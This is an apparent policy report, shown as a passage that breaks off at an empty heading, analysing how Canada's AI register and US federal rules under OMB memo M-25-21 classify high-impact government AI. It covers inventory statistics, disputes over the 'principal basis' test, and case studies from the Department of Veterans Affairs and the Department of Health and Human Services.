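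Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, analysed all 409 entries using ADMAPS, a framework for public-sector algorithms. It covers the algorithm, including its data and uncertainty; the bureaucracy around it, including resources, training and law; and the discretion of the people who use it. One of the four researchers coded the entries, and all four then discussed and revised the codes. They also counted the systems by user, developer and stage, and treated missing information as a finding.

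The 86% of systems classed as internal are used primarily by government employees. The abstract describes them as deployed, but only 39% of all systems in the register were in production and 44% were still in development. Systems for internal use can also affect people outside government. For example, border officers use a name-matching tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, and it draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The tool's entry gives almost no information about how officers review a flag, or whether a flag is advice or triggers a compulsory check.

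Departments rarely explain in their entries how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, even for tools used in medical decisions and security screening. Some signal uncertainty by describing their systems as pilots or experiments, while others stress accuracy and reliability, as in the entry for a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers. Many write about speed and productivity without mentioning that the system can be wrong.

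Much of this follows from the register's fields. *Canada's proposed AI Register*, by the law scholar Teresa Scassa, describes these fields, which include the system's purpose, users, developer, stage, data sources and expected results. None of the fields she lists concerns training, error rates or human review, so an entry that doesn't mention training is weak evidence that staff received none.

The Toronto researchers accept that they studied only what the register discloses. They could not see undocumented systems, informal workarounds or officers at work. Their coding also required interpretation, and they did not calculate how often coders agreed. Another team might disagree about which entries play down uncertainty and which merely omit it. The 86% figure is firmer because it comes from a field that departments filled in.

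### Counting the missing assessments

The register does not show how many of its generative systems have a published AIA. It has no field for AIAs, and departments describe a system's capabilities in free text, so anyone who wanted the number would have to pick out the generative systems by hand and match them with the separate catalogue of assessments. Names are an unreliable guide because they can change. The pay assistant, for example, had become a "virtual assistant" by the end of 2024.

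The nearest figure comes from a separate list kept by a tracking project at Western University in Ontario, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Das and colleagues, who cite the project, also noticed few completed AIAs among the register's entries.

Departments could be following the directive even if the count is low. Many of the systems are still in development. Some may predate April 2020, since the government has used AI since at least 1994. Others belong to exempt institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, for example, does not need an AIA for its system that looks for fraudulent transactions. A department with a similar system would need one, because the government gives estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as an example of work the directive covers.

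Other entries in the register look harder to exempt. Employment and Social Development Canada has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. This is close to the government's example of a summary that officers use to determine eligibility. Scassa suggests that the register link to any published AIA, or at least state whether one exists. If the register also gave the reason for each exemption, readers could tell whether the rule didn't apply to a system or the department hadn't followed it.

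### The second version

In response to complaints about gaps, the Government of Canada (2025) describes the register as a first attempt, a "minimum viable product" in which some entries are incomplete. This is a fair defence of publishing early. However, the government compiled the register from AIAs, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records, so it probably favours systems that someone had already asked about. Officials have not always mentioned these limits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) suggests that the minister tell Parliament that the register "lists where and how federal institutions are using or testing AI".

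The government has not yet published everything it promised. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the register is to cover model training, quality assurance, accountability, measures of success, bias, privacy and security. Those fields would fill several of the gaps the Toronto researchers found.

They would not settle which uses of a general assistant belong in the register. Scassa would leave out an employee's occasional use of an assistant to summarise reading material but include systematic summarising in administrative processes, such as summarising the evidence before a tribunal. An officer who occasionally asks an assistant to summarise a client's file falls between these two cases. Under the scope guide, that summary supports a decision, but there is no project team to complete an AIA or write a register entry.

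Treasury Board consulted the public online from January to March 2026 and promised an autumn report on the responses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set a deadline of the end of 2026 for the second version of the register and reported in June that the draft was on schedule. By early December it did not appear to have published either the report or the new register.

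## United States: the federal test for high-impact AI and the 2025 inventory

Canadian departments exempt a tool from their questionnaire by concluding that it plays no part in an administrative decision. American agencies apply a narrower test: whether the tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency that answers no can skip the federal safeguards but usually still has to report the tool in a public inventory. Outsiders can therefore count how often agencies answer no, but they can seldom check whether the answer was right.

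The federal test for high-impact AI comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. On 3 April 2025, OMB issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21, which applies to new and existing AI in nearly all agencies. It does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its safeguards.

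### The definition and the presumptions

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences. The effect can be legal, material, binding or simply significant, and it must fall on one of these:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to programmes such as education, housing, insurance, credit and employment
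- their access to critical government services or resources
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

An agency has to judge how much a decision matters and how much it relies on the AI's output. To help with the first judgement, OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Many involve physical danger or policing, such as controlling the movement of robots and identifying criminal suspects. The entries most relevant to generative AI cover medical diagnosis and treatment, eligibility for benefits, risk assessments of foreign nationals (including asylum seekers), the hiring and discipline of federal employees, and translations that directly inform an agency's decision.

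An agency official can rebut the presumption by writing down why the use does not meet the definition and notifying the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency does not need OMB's approval, but OMB can ask to see the determination. The memorandum also directs agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it.

The wording of OMB's list could lead two agencies to report the same tool under different labels. OMB introduces it as a list of purposes for which AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision is presumed high-impact. An agency that thinks its tool is not a principal basis can therefore conclude that the presumption never applied and skip the written rebuttal. Another agency with the same view of the tool might treat it as presumed high-impact and rebut the presumption.

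OMB does not define "principal basis". It says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so human review does not automatically exempt a tool. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed categories without being high-impact, if nobody uses its output as a principal basis. An American agency could cite the footnote to argue that a tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser is not high-impact, and critics could cite the sentence about oversight in response.

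### What a high-impact rating requires

Canada's questionnaire produces four levels with different duties. M-25-21 has one category, and every high-impact use needs the same seven safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the agency has to do | Where it has discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results it expects in real use and plan how to reduce risks | If it cannot inspect the model, it may test by sending queries and observing the answers |
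| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, plus an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
| Monitoring | Test periodically and have people look for harm | Only "where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | The agency sets the frequency |
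| Human oversight | Provide oversight, a way to intervene and a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate", and an existing appeals process may be enough |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the tool | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment has to cover the effects of not using AI, which the Canadian questionnaire barely counts. It also has to compare the tool with the agency's existing process.

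If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the programme's results. The official who signs may therefore be the one who most wants the tool, but must at least receive the independent reviewer's comments first.

Chief AI officers have a similar conflict. They run the process for rating uses, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum presents them as "change agents and AI advocates". They also control the two ways around the safeguards. One is an exemption for pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. During a pilot, people who deal with the system should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB does not say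 how large or how long a pilot can be.

The other way is a waiver, which the chief AI officer can grant for a specific use after finding in writing that following a safeguard would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it each year and publish a summary. This makes waivers easier for the public to track than rebuttals. In its reporting instructions for 2025, OMB told agencies how to publish summaries of their waivers but not of their determinations.

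### From "significantly influence" to "principal basis"

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum with two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter, describes the change as a move from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to uses that are the "principal basis" for them.

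The wording changed less than that, because M-24-10 already had "principal basis" in its definition of rights-impacting AI and used "control or significantly influence" in its list of presumed uses. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* explained in January 2025 that agencies had to apply both parts. If a tool significantly influenced a listed decision, it was presumed to be rights-impacting unless the agency made the case that it wasn't. Under M-25-21, the stricter phrase, "principal basis", also applies to the list.

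An official deciding on a benefit might read an AI summary of the claim and then skim the file. The summary probably has a significant influence, because it affects what the official looks for. Under the old list, the agency would have had to presume that the tool was rights-impacting unless it could explain why it was not. Under the new one, the agency can conclude at the outset that the decision was based on the file rather than the summary.

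OMB wrote "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one principal basis, and the summary and the file could both qualify. Brookings quotes the phrase as "the principal basis", which allows only one. An agency that reads it that way, or asks whether the AI was the sole basis, applies a narrower test than OMB's.

In M-25-21, OMB recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. It does not require safeguards for those risks unless the output is also a principal basis for the decision.

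### What agencies have to report

The public learns about these ratings mainly from the annual inventory, and OMB sets the inventory's questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has two tracks.

On the individual track, an agency describes each use separately, including uses still in development or retired in the past year. It states the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits, the outputs, the supplier, the training or test data and whether the tool handles personal information. It also says whether the use is high-impact.

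A use that is both high-impact and fully deployed brings nine more questions. The agency has to report whether it has:

- tested the tool before deployment
- completed an impact assessment
- identified potential impacts, and how
- had the use independently reviewed
- set up monitoring
- trained the operators
- provided a fail-safe
- established an appeals process
- consulted users and the public

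Of the nine questions, only the one about potential impacts takes a free-text answer, so an agency can report that it tested a tool without giving the error rate. Agencies do not have to answer any of the questions for high-impact pilots.

On the collective track, an agency certifies which of 20 common tasks it uses AI for, and it can report each task once for all its offices. Many are standard uses of generative AI, including writing first drafts, improving text, summarising long reports, generating code, searching the agency's own information, and transcribing or summarising virtual meetings. The list also includes non-generative uses, such as unlocking a phone by face and planning travel routes.

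An agency must still report any of these tasks individually if the use is high-impact, so the rating determines how much the public learns as well as which safeguards apply. The entry for virtual meetings also mentions interviews, so its wording would cover a tool that summarised asylum interviews held by video. If the agency decided that the summaries were not a principal basis for asylum decisions, it could report the tool on the same line as its tools for meeting notes.

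OMB tells each agency to include a use in its inventory when in doubt, and bars agencies from withholding one to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Agencies can still withhold uses that Freedom of Information Act exemptions would protect, and the Department of Defense does not have to submit an inventory.

### The 2025 results

OMB's consolidated file for 2025, which it last updated on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies rated 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. They placed another 110 in a new category for uses that they presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be.

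Agencies presumed at most 555 uses to be high-impact, since some of the 445 may be outside OMB's 15 categories. They rebutted the presumption for 110 of them, or at least about a fifth. The true rate is higher if some agencies marked listed uses as "not high-impact" without going through the rebuttal.

Three departments account for most of the 445 high-impact uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reconstructs OMB's file, lists 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at the Department of Homeland Security. Excluding Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, 7% of the government's reported uses are high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, more than any other department, and rated 2 of them high-impact.

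Brookings compares the 12.3% with 16.5% in 2024, when agencies flagged 351 uses as rights- or safety-impacting. Part of the fall comes from changes in NASA's reporting rather than from the narrower rule. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, only one of which is high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA said it had begun to include research it had previously left out. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%, so NASA accounts for more than a third of the fall.

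The size of the fall also depends on which 2024 file one uses:

| Inventory | Uses | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, early version | 1,757 | about 13% |
| 2024, later version | about 2,130 | 16.5% |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 12.3% |

The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* links to a 2024 file that was current on 16 December 2024, while OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* summarises a version from 23 January 2025. The lower total probably comes from the December file. *AI in Action*, the official summary of the 2024 results, gives the flagged share as about 13%, and the share has hardly changed since. The January file is the better baseline because it includes more uses.

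The same difference explains why Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses, while Brookings reports 69%. Government Executive also counts 56 participating agencies and Brookings 41, perhaps because some agencies submitted a return without listing any individual uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) says that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses, but agencies gave no stage for 338 of these, which leaves 1,480 recorded as piloted or deployed.

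### The same uses, two years running

Wirtschafter matched the two inventories by agency and name to see whether agencies had relabelled their uses, and found more than 1,000 uses in both. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept the label under the new rule and 32 lost it. Eight others gained it, including some in healthcare billing and diagnosis.

Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses include machine learning that helps sort threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. OMB's published list of fields does not include one for such reasons, but agencies gave some anyway.

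The 85% figure is reassuring about established tools, but it covers only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. The other 144 had no match because they had been renamed, retired or dropped, or for some other reason. Matched uses also account for only 183 (41%) of the 445 uses labelled high-impact in 2025. An agency rating a new tool does not have to reverse its own earlier judgement, as it would when removing an old label. A narrower test could therefore affect new tools more, and the matching cannot show that effect.

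Wirtschafter also found inconsistent ratings. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one rated it high-impact. Department of Homeland Security offices disagreed about how to treat outputs that were not the only basis for a decision.

More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required details about safeguards, even though the file was last updated 11 days after the deadline for putting the safeguards in place. Wirtschafter counted a safeguard as missing if the agency reported it as in progress for a tool already in use. That is fair given the duty to test before deployment, but it means the 85% includes uses for which agencies were still working on a safeguard as well as uses for which they left the answer blank.

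AI Analytics reports a lower figure, with no answer for about 71% of high-impact uses on each safeguard. It counts all 445 uses, including pilots and unfinished projects whose agencies did not have to answer, so the missing answers are a poor measure of non-compliance. Where agencies did answer, they reported an established appeals process for 16 uses and one in progress for 78, and marked the question not applicable for 34. For every safeguard, agencies reported more work in progress than finished.

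FedScoop found that several agencies revised their inventories around the April deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. Agencies' own files can be newer than OMB's copy. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, for example, was first published for 2025 in February, and the agency replaced one of the files in May. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its risk management more fully in 2024 than in 2025.

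### Where generative AI appears

OMB's inventory file has a field for the type of AI, so analysts can separate the generative uses from the rest. Brookings, FedScoop and AI Analytics sort the 2025 uses by agency, stage or subject, but none reports what share of the generative uses is high-impact. The best official count of generative uses is from 2024.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 11 agencies and asked them to confirm which uses were generative. It found 32 generative uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, a rise from 6% to 25% of the agencies' AI uses. About 61% of the 282 supported internal work, such as writing, searching for information and summarising reports. Another 15% concerned government services and 9% health. GAO did not report how many of these generative uses the agencies had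 flagged as rights- or safety-impacting.

Internal writing and searching will rarely meet the definition of high-impact AI, so probably only a small share of generative AI uses are high-impact. But some summarising does meet the definition. Government Executive lists a Veterans Affairs tool called "Summarization of Clinical Data" among the high-impact uses.

The high-impact share of generative uses would also be too high if calculated directly from the 2025 file, because agencies must list every high-impact use individually but can report routine drafting collectively. A hypothetical agency might individually list ten generative uses, two of them high-impact, and have 20 offices that draft emails with a chatbot. Its high-impact share would be 20% in the file, but 7% (2 out of 30) if each office's drafting counted as a use.

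A single collective entry in the inventory may cover thousands of employees using AI for work that nobody has described. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the phrase was "extremely narrow as a definition". Friedler objects that it makes little technical sense, because high-impact systems usually combine software with a person and it can be very hard to tell how much each contributed to the result. She thinks the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

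The administration defends the narrower test first as a way to reduce delay. When the White House (2025) announced the memorandum, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a widening gap in adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." The seven safeguards take staff time, and OMB wants agencies to spend that time in proportion to the risk. Friedler's question is easier to answer but would cover far more uses, including a search tool that finds the regulation an official applies. Few assessments have been published in Canada, which suggests that a broad test does not guarantee them either.

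In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, made the most developed argument for the narrow reading. In its blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complained that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies had been too cautious about the high-impact standard. The accompanying memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, sets out how agencies may apply the test to hiring.

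OMB presumes that AI used in hiring is high-impact, but OPM concluded that it generally isn't when it helps to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring data. OPM argues, as quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM says that having a human overseer isn't enough to exempt a tool. It argues that the official's own review and evaluation "supply the decision's own justification".

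This is a better argument than pointing to a person in the loop, because it sets a standard for what that person has to do. It works only if officials meet that standard for every decision, including rejections. Suppose a tool ranks 400 applicants and an official carefully reviews the top 20. The official can justify choosing among those 20, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 380. An official who studied all 400 files would save much less time.

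Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions but called OPM's view of applicant evaluations the memo's "most striking example" of a worrying conclusion. A tool can summarise a candidate and recommend a decision, probably with a large effect on the outcome, and still be exempt from the safeguards. Anex-Ries and OPM agree that a high-impact rating does not forbid a use, but they disagree about whether agencies should have to test, monitor and assess a tool that influences a decision without being its stated basis.

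### What agencies say is hard

The administration's argument depends on AI risk rules being a large part of what holds agencies back. GAO asked 12 agencies, including the Department of Defense, about their difficulties with generative AI. The audit ran from June 2024 to July 2025, mostly under the older rules.

Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies said that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could get in its way. That supports the administration, but the examples in GAO's report are rules on cybersecurity, data privacy and buying technology, which narrowing the high-impact test does not change. Eight agencies lacked technical resources and seven lacked money. Six had trouble attracting or developing staff with the right skills, and six had trouble keeping their acceptable-use policies up to date.

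Five agencies mentioned biased or false output. Officials from Defense and NASA added that some users do not understand how a system produces its results and can be falsely certain of them. This matters for OPM's standard, because an official who trusts the output too much is unlikely to evaluate its reasoning independently.

For tools below the high-impact threshold, the main control is each agency's own policy. In M-25-21, OMB gave agencies 270 days, until the end of December 2025, to write a policy on generative AI. Of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed, 11 reported that they already had guidelines on appropriate use, and all 12 restricted generative AI in some way. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, allowed only public information in commercial tools. These limits protect data but don't determine how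 far an official may rely on a summary.

### Changes since April 2025

OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21. In December 2025 it issued a separate memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which complements its rules on buying AI. OPM was still applying the definition from M-25-21 at the end of August 2026.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" and say "super intelligence" instead, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey writes in a commentary, *AI by any other name?*, that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. An internal State Department cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but not to legal language or historical records, DiMolfetta and Heckman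 reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

The high-impact test should work as before, because M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute, which the president cannot rewrite by order. The new name could still make the records harder to use, because agencies may adopt it in their next inventories, and anyone comparing those with earlier years would have to search for both terms.

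## United States: how health and homeland security departments applied the test

OMB leaves each agency to judge whether a tool's output is a principal basis for a decision. In 2025, two departments that both work in health labelled very different shares of their reported uses high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits to former members of the armed forces, labelled 215 of 367, or 59%. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which regulates medicines, funds research and runs public health insurance, labelled 2 of 447.

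The gap predates the current, narrower test. In 2024, under the Biden administration's definitions, VA flagged 145 of 227 uses and HHS flagged 4 of 271, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025).

VA's 215 high-impact uses include tools that the department has retired. A Washington Post analysis, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026), counted 174 high-impact uses in development or operation at VA. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that VA listed 72 uses as retired, and the other 41 high-impact uses were probably among them.

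### Generative uses at the two departments

VA tends to label a tool high-impact when it has a single clinical or benefits task. The label covers Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, and the tool for summarising clinical data. Military Times also lists the chatbot on VA's website, although that may be an older kind that picks from prepared answers. VA gives staff two general assistants as well: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It labelled neither high-impact, and its leaders compared them to search engines in interviews for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

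The two high-impact uses at HHS both check people's identity. One would verify adults who apply to take in a migrant child, using computer vision. The other, iVeri-Fi, applies business rules in a system for eligibility workers. Neither description suggests generative AI, so HHS has probably rated none of its generative uses high-impact. These four come from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* and FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*:

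- ACF Horizons extracts details from notices about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. HHS presumed that it was high-impact and then decided that it was not, because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices".
- Scholarship Insight, still in development, would read application essays for health service and nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not even presume that this was high-impact.
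- The Office for Civil Rights is piloting ChatGPT in its investigations, to explain legal concepts in plain language and find patterns in court rulings on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It gives staffing shortages as the reason for the pilot.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is piloting OpenAI's Deep Research to write reports from large volumes of research. It cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts led to "successful, high-quality reports".

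Agencies must give written reasons for rebutting the presumption that a use is high-impact, but not for applying the label, so VA did not have to explain the 215 uses it labeled high-impact. Its press secretary at the time, Pete Kasperowicz, told Nextgov/FCW that "VA clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. Other departments cite similar human oversight as a reason not to apply the label. VA applied it anyway, in line with OMB's statement that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

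### Different functions or different readings

The percentages differ mostly because the departments do different work. VA treats patients, and in 2025 a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that a large proportion of its AI uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. OMB presumes that medical devices are high-impact. HHS leaves most patient care to others, and much of its generative AI is chatbots for its own staff. Government Executive's *HHS’ 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots* counted seven entries for one chatbot, ChatCDC, which extracts information from documents, writes code and suggests edits.

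A rough upper limit supports this explanation. HHS rebutted the presumption for 13 uses, and the Washington Post found 89 HHS projects connected to medical care. If HHS had labelled all of these high-impact, in addition to the 2 uses it did label, it would have had at most 104 high-impact uses, or 23% of its inventory. That is far more than it reported but well below VA's 59%.

Function does not explain why similar tools got different labels, however:

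| Task | Labelled high-impact | Not labelled high-impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move facts from records into a form or database | VA's tool for toxic exposure memos | HHS's ACF Horizons; Homeland Security's ELITE |
| Score applicants | Homeland Security's résumé screening tool | HHS's Scholarship Insight |
| Draft clinical notes | VA's Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |

VA's memo tool uses a veteran's records to fill in answers about exposure to toxic substances for the staff who process benefit claims. The tool may not be generative, but OMB's test does not depend on the type of AI. VA reports that the tool has helped with more than 181,000 forms at 98.12% accuracy, saving about 18 minutes on each. If the accuracy figure applies to whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error before a claims processor checked them. VA's judgement was easier than HHS's on Horizons because eligibility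 for benefits is on OMB's list and the memo feeds into a claim.

The different treatment of the scoring tools is harder to justify. The list names federal hiring, which explains why the résumé tool is labeled high-impact. It does not mention scholarships, but the definition of high-impact AI covers access to education, and an applicant with a low first score may never get a careful reading. HHS and Homeland Security could both argue that staff will make the final choice of scholarship winners or recruits, so that argument does not distinguish the tools.

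The two health departments had also prepared differently. In 2024 VA wrote an internal guide that listed typical AI uses, rated each one and explained the ratings. In September 2025, while it was compiling its inventory, HHS still planned to develop "clear metrics to evaluate potential high-impact use", according to its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), so its divisions may have been rating their tools without a common standard. It also lacked a waiver procedure.

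Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology suspects a worse problem than lack of preparation, asking whether HHS had read the definition faithfully or made "an opportunistic reading". Anex-Ries also complained that the department's justifications were two sentences long. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. NASA's single high-impact use is better explained by the agency's function, since much of its inventory is research. But AI Analytics found that NASA also withheld details of 15 uses, of 24 withheld across the government.

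### ACF Horizons

The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of HHS's Administration for Children and Families (ACF), cares for migrant children who are in the country without a parent. When Customs and Border Protection officers separate a child from a parent, their agency has to send the office certain details about the parent. The requirement follows the *Ms. L. v. ICE* settlement, which limits when the government may separate families. The details arrive as a block of free text, sometimes with required items missing, and HHS said the office used to track them "manually and inconsistently".

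ACF Horizons puts the details into a structured record and checks whether each required item is there. The office's intake staff then do the final review, ask the border agency for anything missing and update the child's profile.

The tool uses generative AI. In its 2024 inventory entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, HHS explained that it had not trained its own model and was "prompting secure commercially-available LLMs". The models run on software from Palantir, an American data analysis company. They fill in fields instead of writing paragraphs, but they generate the contents the same way a chatbot generates a sentence, so they can misread a name or add a detail that is not in the notice.

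HHS rated the tool safety-impacting in 2024, when it was still in development. A year later it justified removing the extra safeguards by saying that the tool only extracts data and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision OMB's rule covers. The argument has some merit because staff review the output, the old manual tracking was poor, and a missing item leads to a question to the border agency rather than a decision about the child.

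If the model marks an item as missing when it is there, staff send an unnecessary message. But if it enters the wrong name for a parent, the record looks complete and nobody has a reason to ask about it. Intake staff would then have to catch the error by comparing the record with the original text. The 2024 entry gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often they would need to make such corrections. Anex-Ries calls the margin of error for such uses "extremely low".

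Nothing in HHS's two descriptions suggests that the tool's function changed between the ratings. The rule changed, or HHS's reading of it did. Under the old rule, the presumption applied to any tool that significantly influenced a listed decision, and accurate details about a child's parents could well meet that standard. HHS can therefore defend the new rating as a correct use of a narrower test, but testing and monitoring would have been as useful as before.

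A second ACF tool, for reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care, also lost its label. In 2024 HHS said the tool would recommend which reports staff should handle first. In 2025 it described a similar tool that extracts data and checks that forms are complete, with no mention of priorities. If HHS dropped the ranking, the lower rating was reasonable, because the ranking would have helped determine which child got attention first. The title also changed, and the HHS inventory has no identifying numbers to show whether the two entries describe the same tool.

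HHS gave weaker answers on privacy. In 2024, it answered "N/A" when asked whether Horizons involved personal information that the agency maintained, although the tool is meant to update children's profiles with details about their parents. It described the privacy review as "ongoing". According to FedScoop, only one HHS entry in the 2025 inventory included the location of a published privacy assessment.

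### VA's chat tools and the inspector general

VA's independent inspector general found that clinicians were using the two general assistants for the same kind of work as the high-impact scribe. It first warned of a possible risk to patients in January 2026, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and published its full findings in June.

VA allows staff to enter patient information into both assistants. Two employees had built an application for sharing prompts, and the inspectors reviewed all 135 prompts in it. They classed 79 (59%) as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. Employees who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic about the assistants than most, so the share may not be the same across all use. VA has no way to measure how much use is clinical.

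VA's inventory includes Copilot Chat in a collective list of commercial products that more than 50,000 of its staff use for tasks such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and summarising reports, Military Times reported. OMB created the collective list because it considered separate entries for every commercial tool impracticable. But the list records standard tasks, and a doctor who pastes a transcript into Copilot Chat and asks for a visit note is using it for a task that VA treats as high-impact when the scribe does it. Copilot Chat is available to everyone at VA, whereas GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* reported that about 4,000 staff use the scribe.

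The inspectors rejected the comparison with a search engine. A search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool combines its sources into new text that can go into a patient's record. The inspectors cited Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025), who found that 1.5% of the output in AI-written clinical notes was made up. The researchers judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect a diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Serious made-up content was therefore about 0.7% of the output, and serious omissions were about 0.6% of the relevant sentences. The rates for VA's own tools could be higher or lower because they depend on the prompt, and VA does not test the prompts that staff share.

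VA would have had trouble noticing such errors. Staff report medical errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But the system had no category for AI, and VA cannot tell which records staff wrote with an AI assistant. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety had met with VA's digital health office about AI only once.

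To explain why VA had held back, one leader told the inspectors that official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which is close to what OMB wrote in M-25-21. The inspectors cited the same memorandum for the opposite conclusion, because it also includes an instruction to manage AI in proportion to the risk. The text supports both readings, but VA's is harder to defend for the scribe, which drafts clinical notes, because the department had already rated the tool's risk.

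The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that VA define which clinical uses are allowed, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the assistants, and track AI in its safety reporting. VA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. It promised guidance that would require performance tests, impact assessments and monitoring for general assistants in clinical work, with penalties for misuse. Its target date is April 2027, a year after the deadline for high-impact tools. VA did not say whether it would change the rating.

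The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They declared that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, and they said they had checked the output against the source material. This is a careful version of the argument that other agencies make, because the inspectors described their checking. VA has no comparable account of what clinicians do with a draft note.

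### Homeland Security's exemptions

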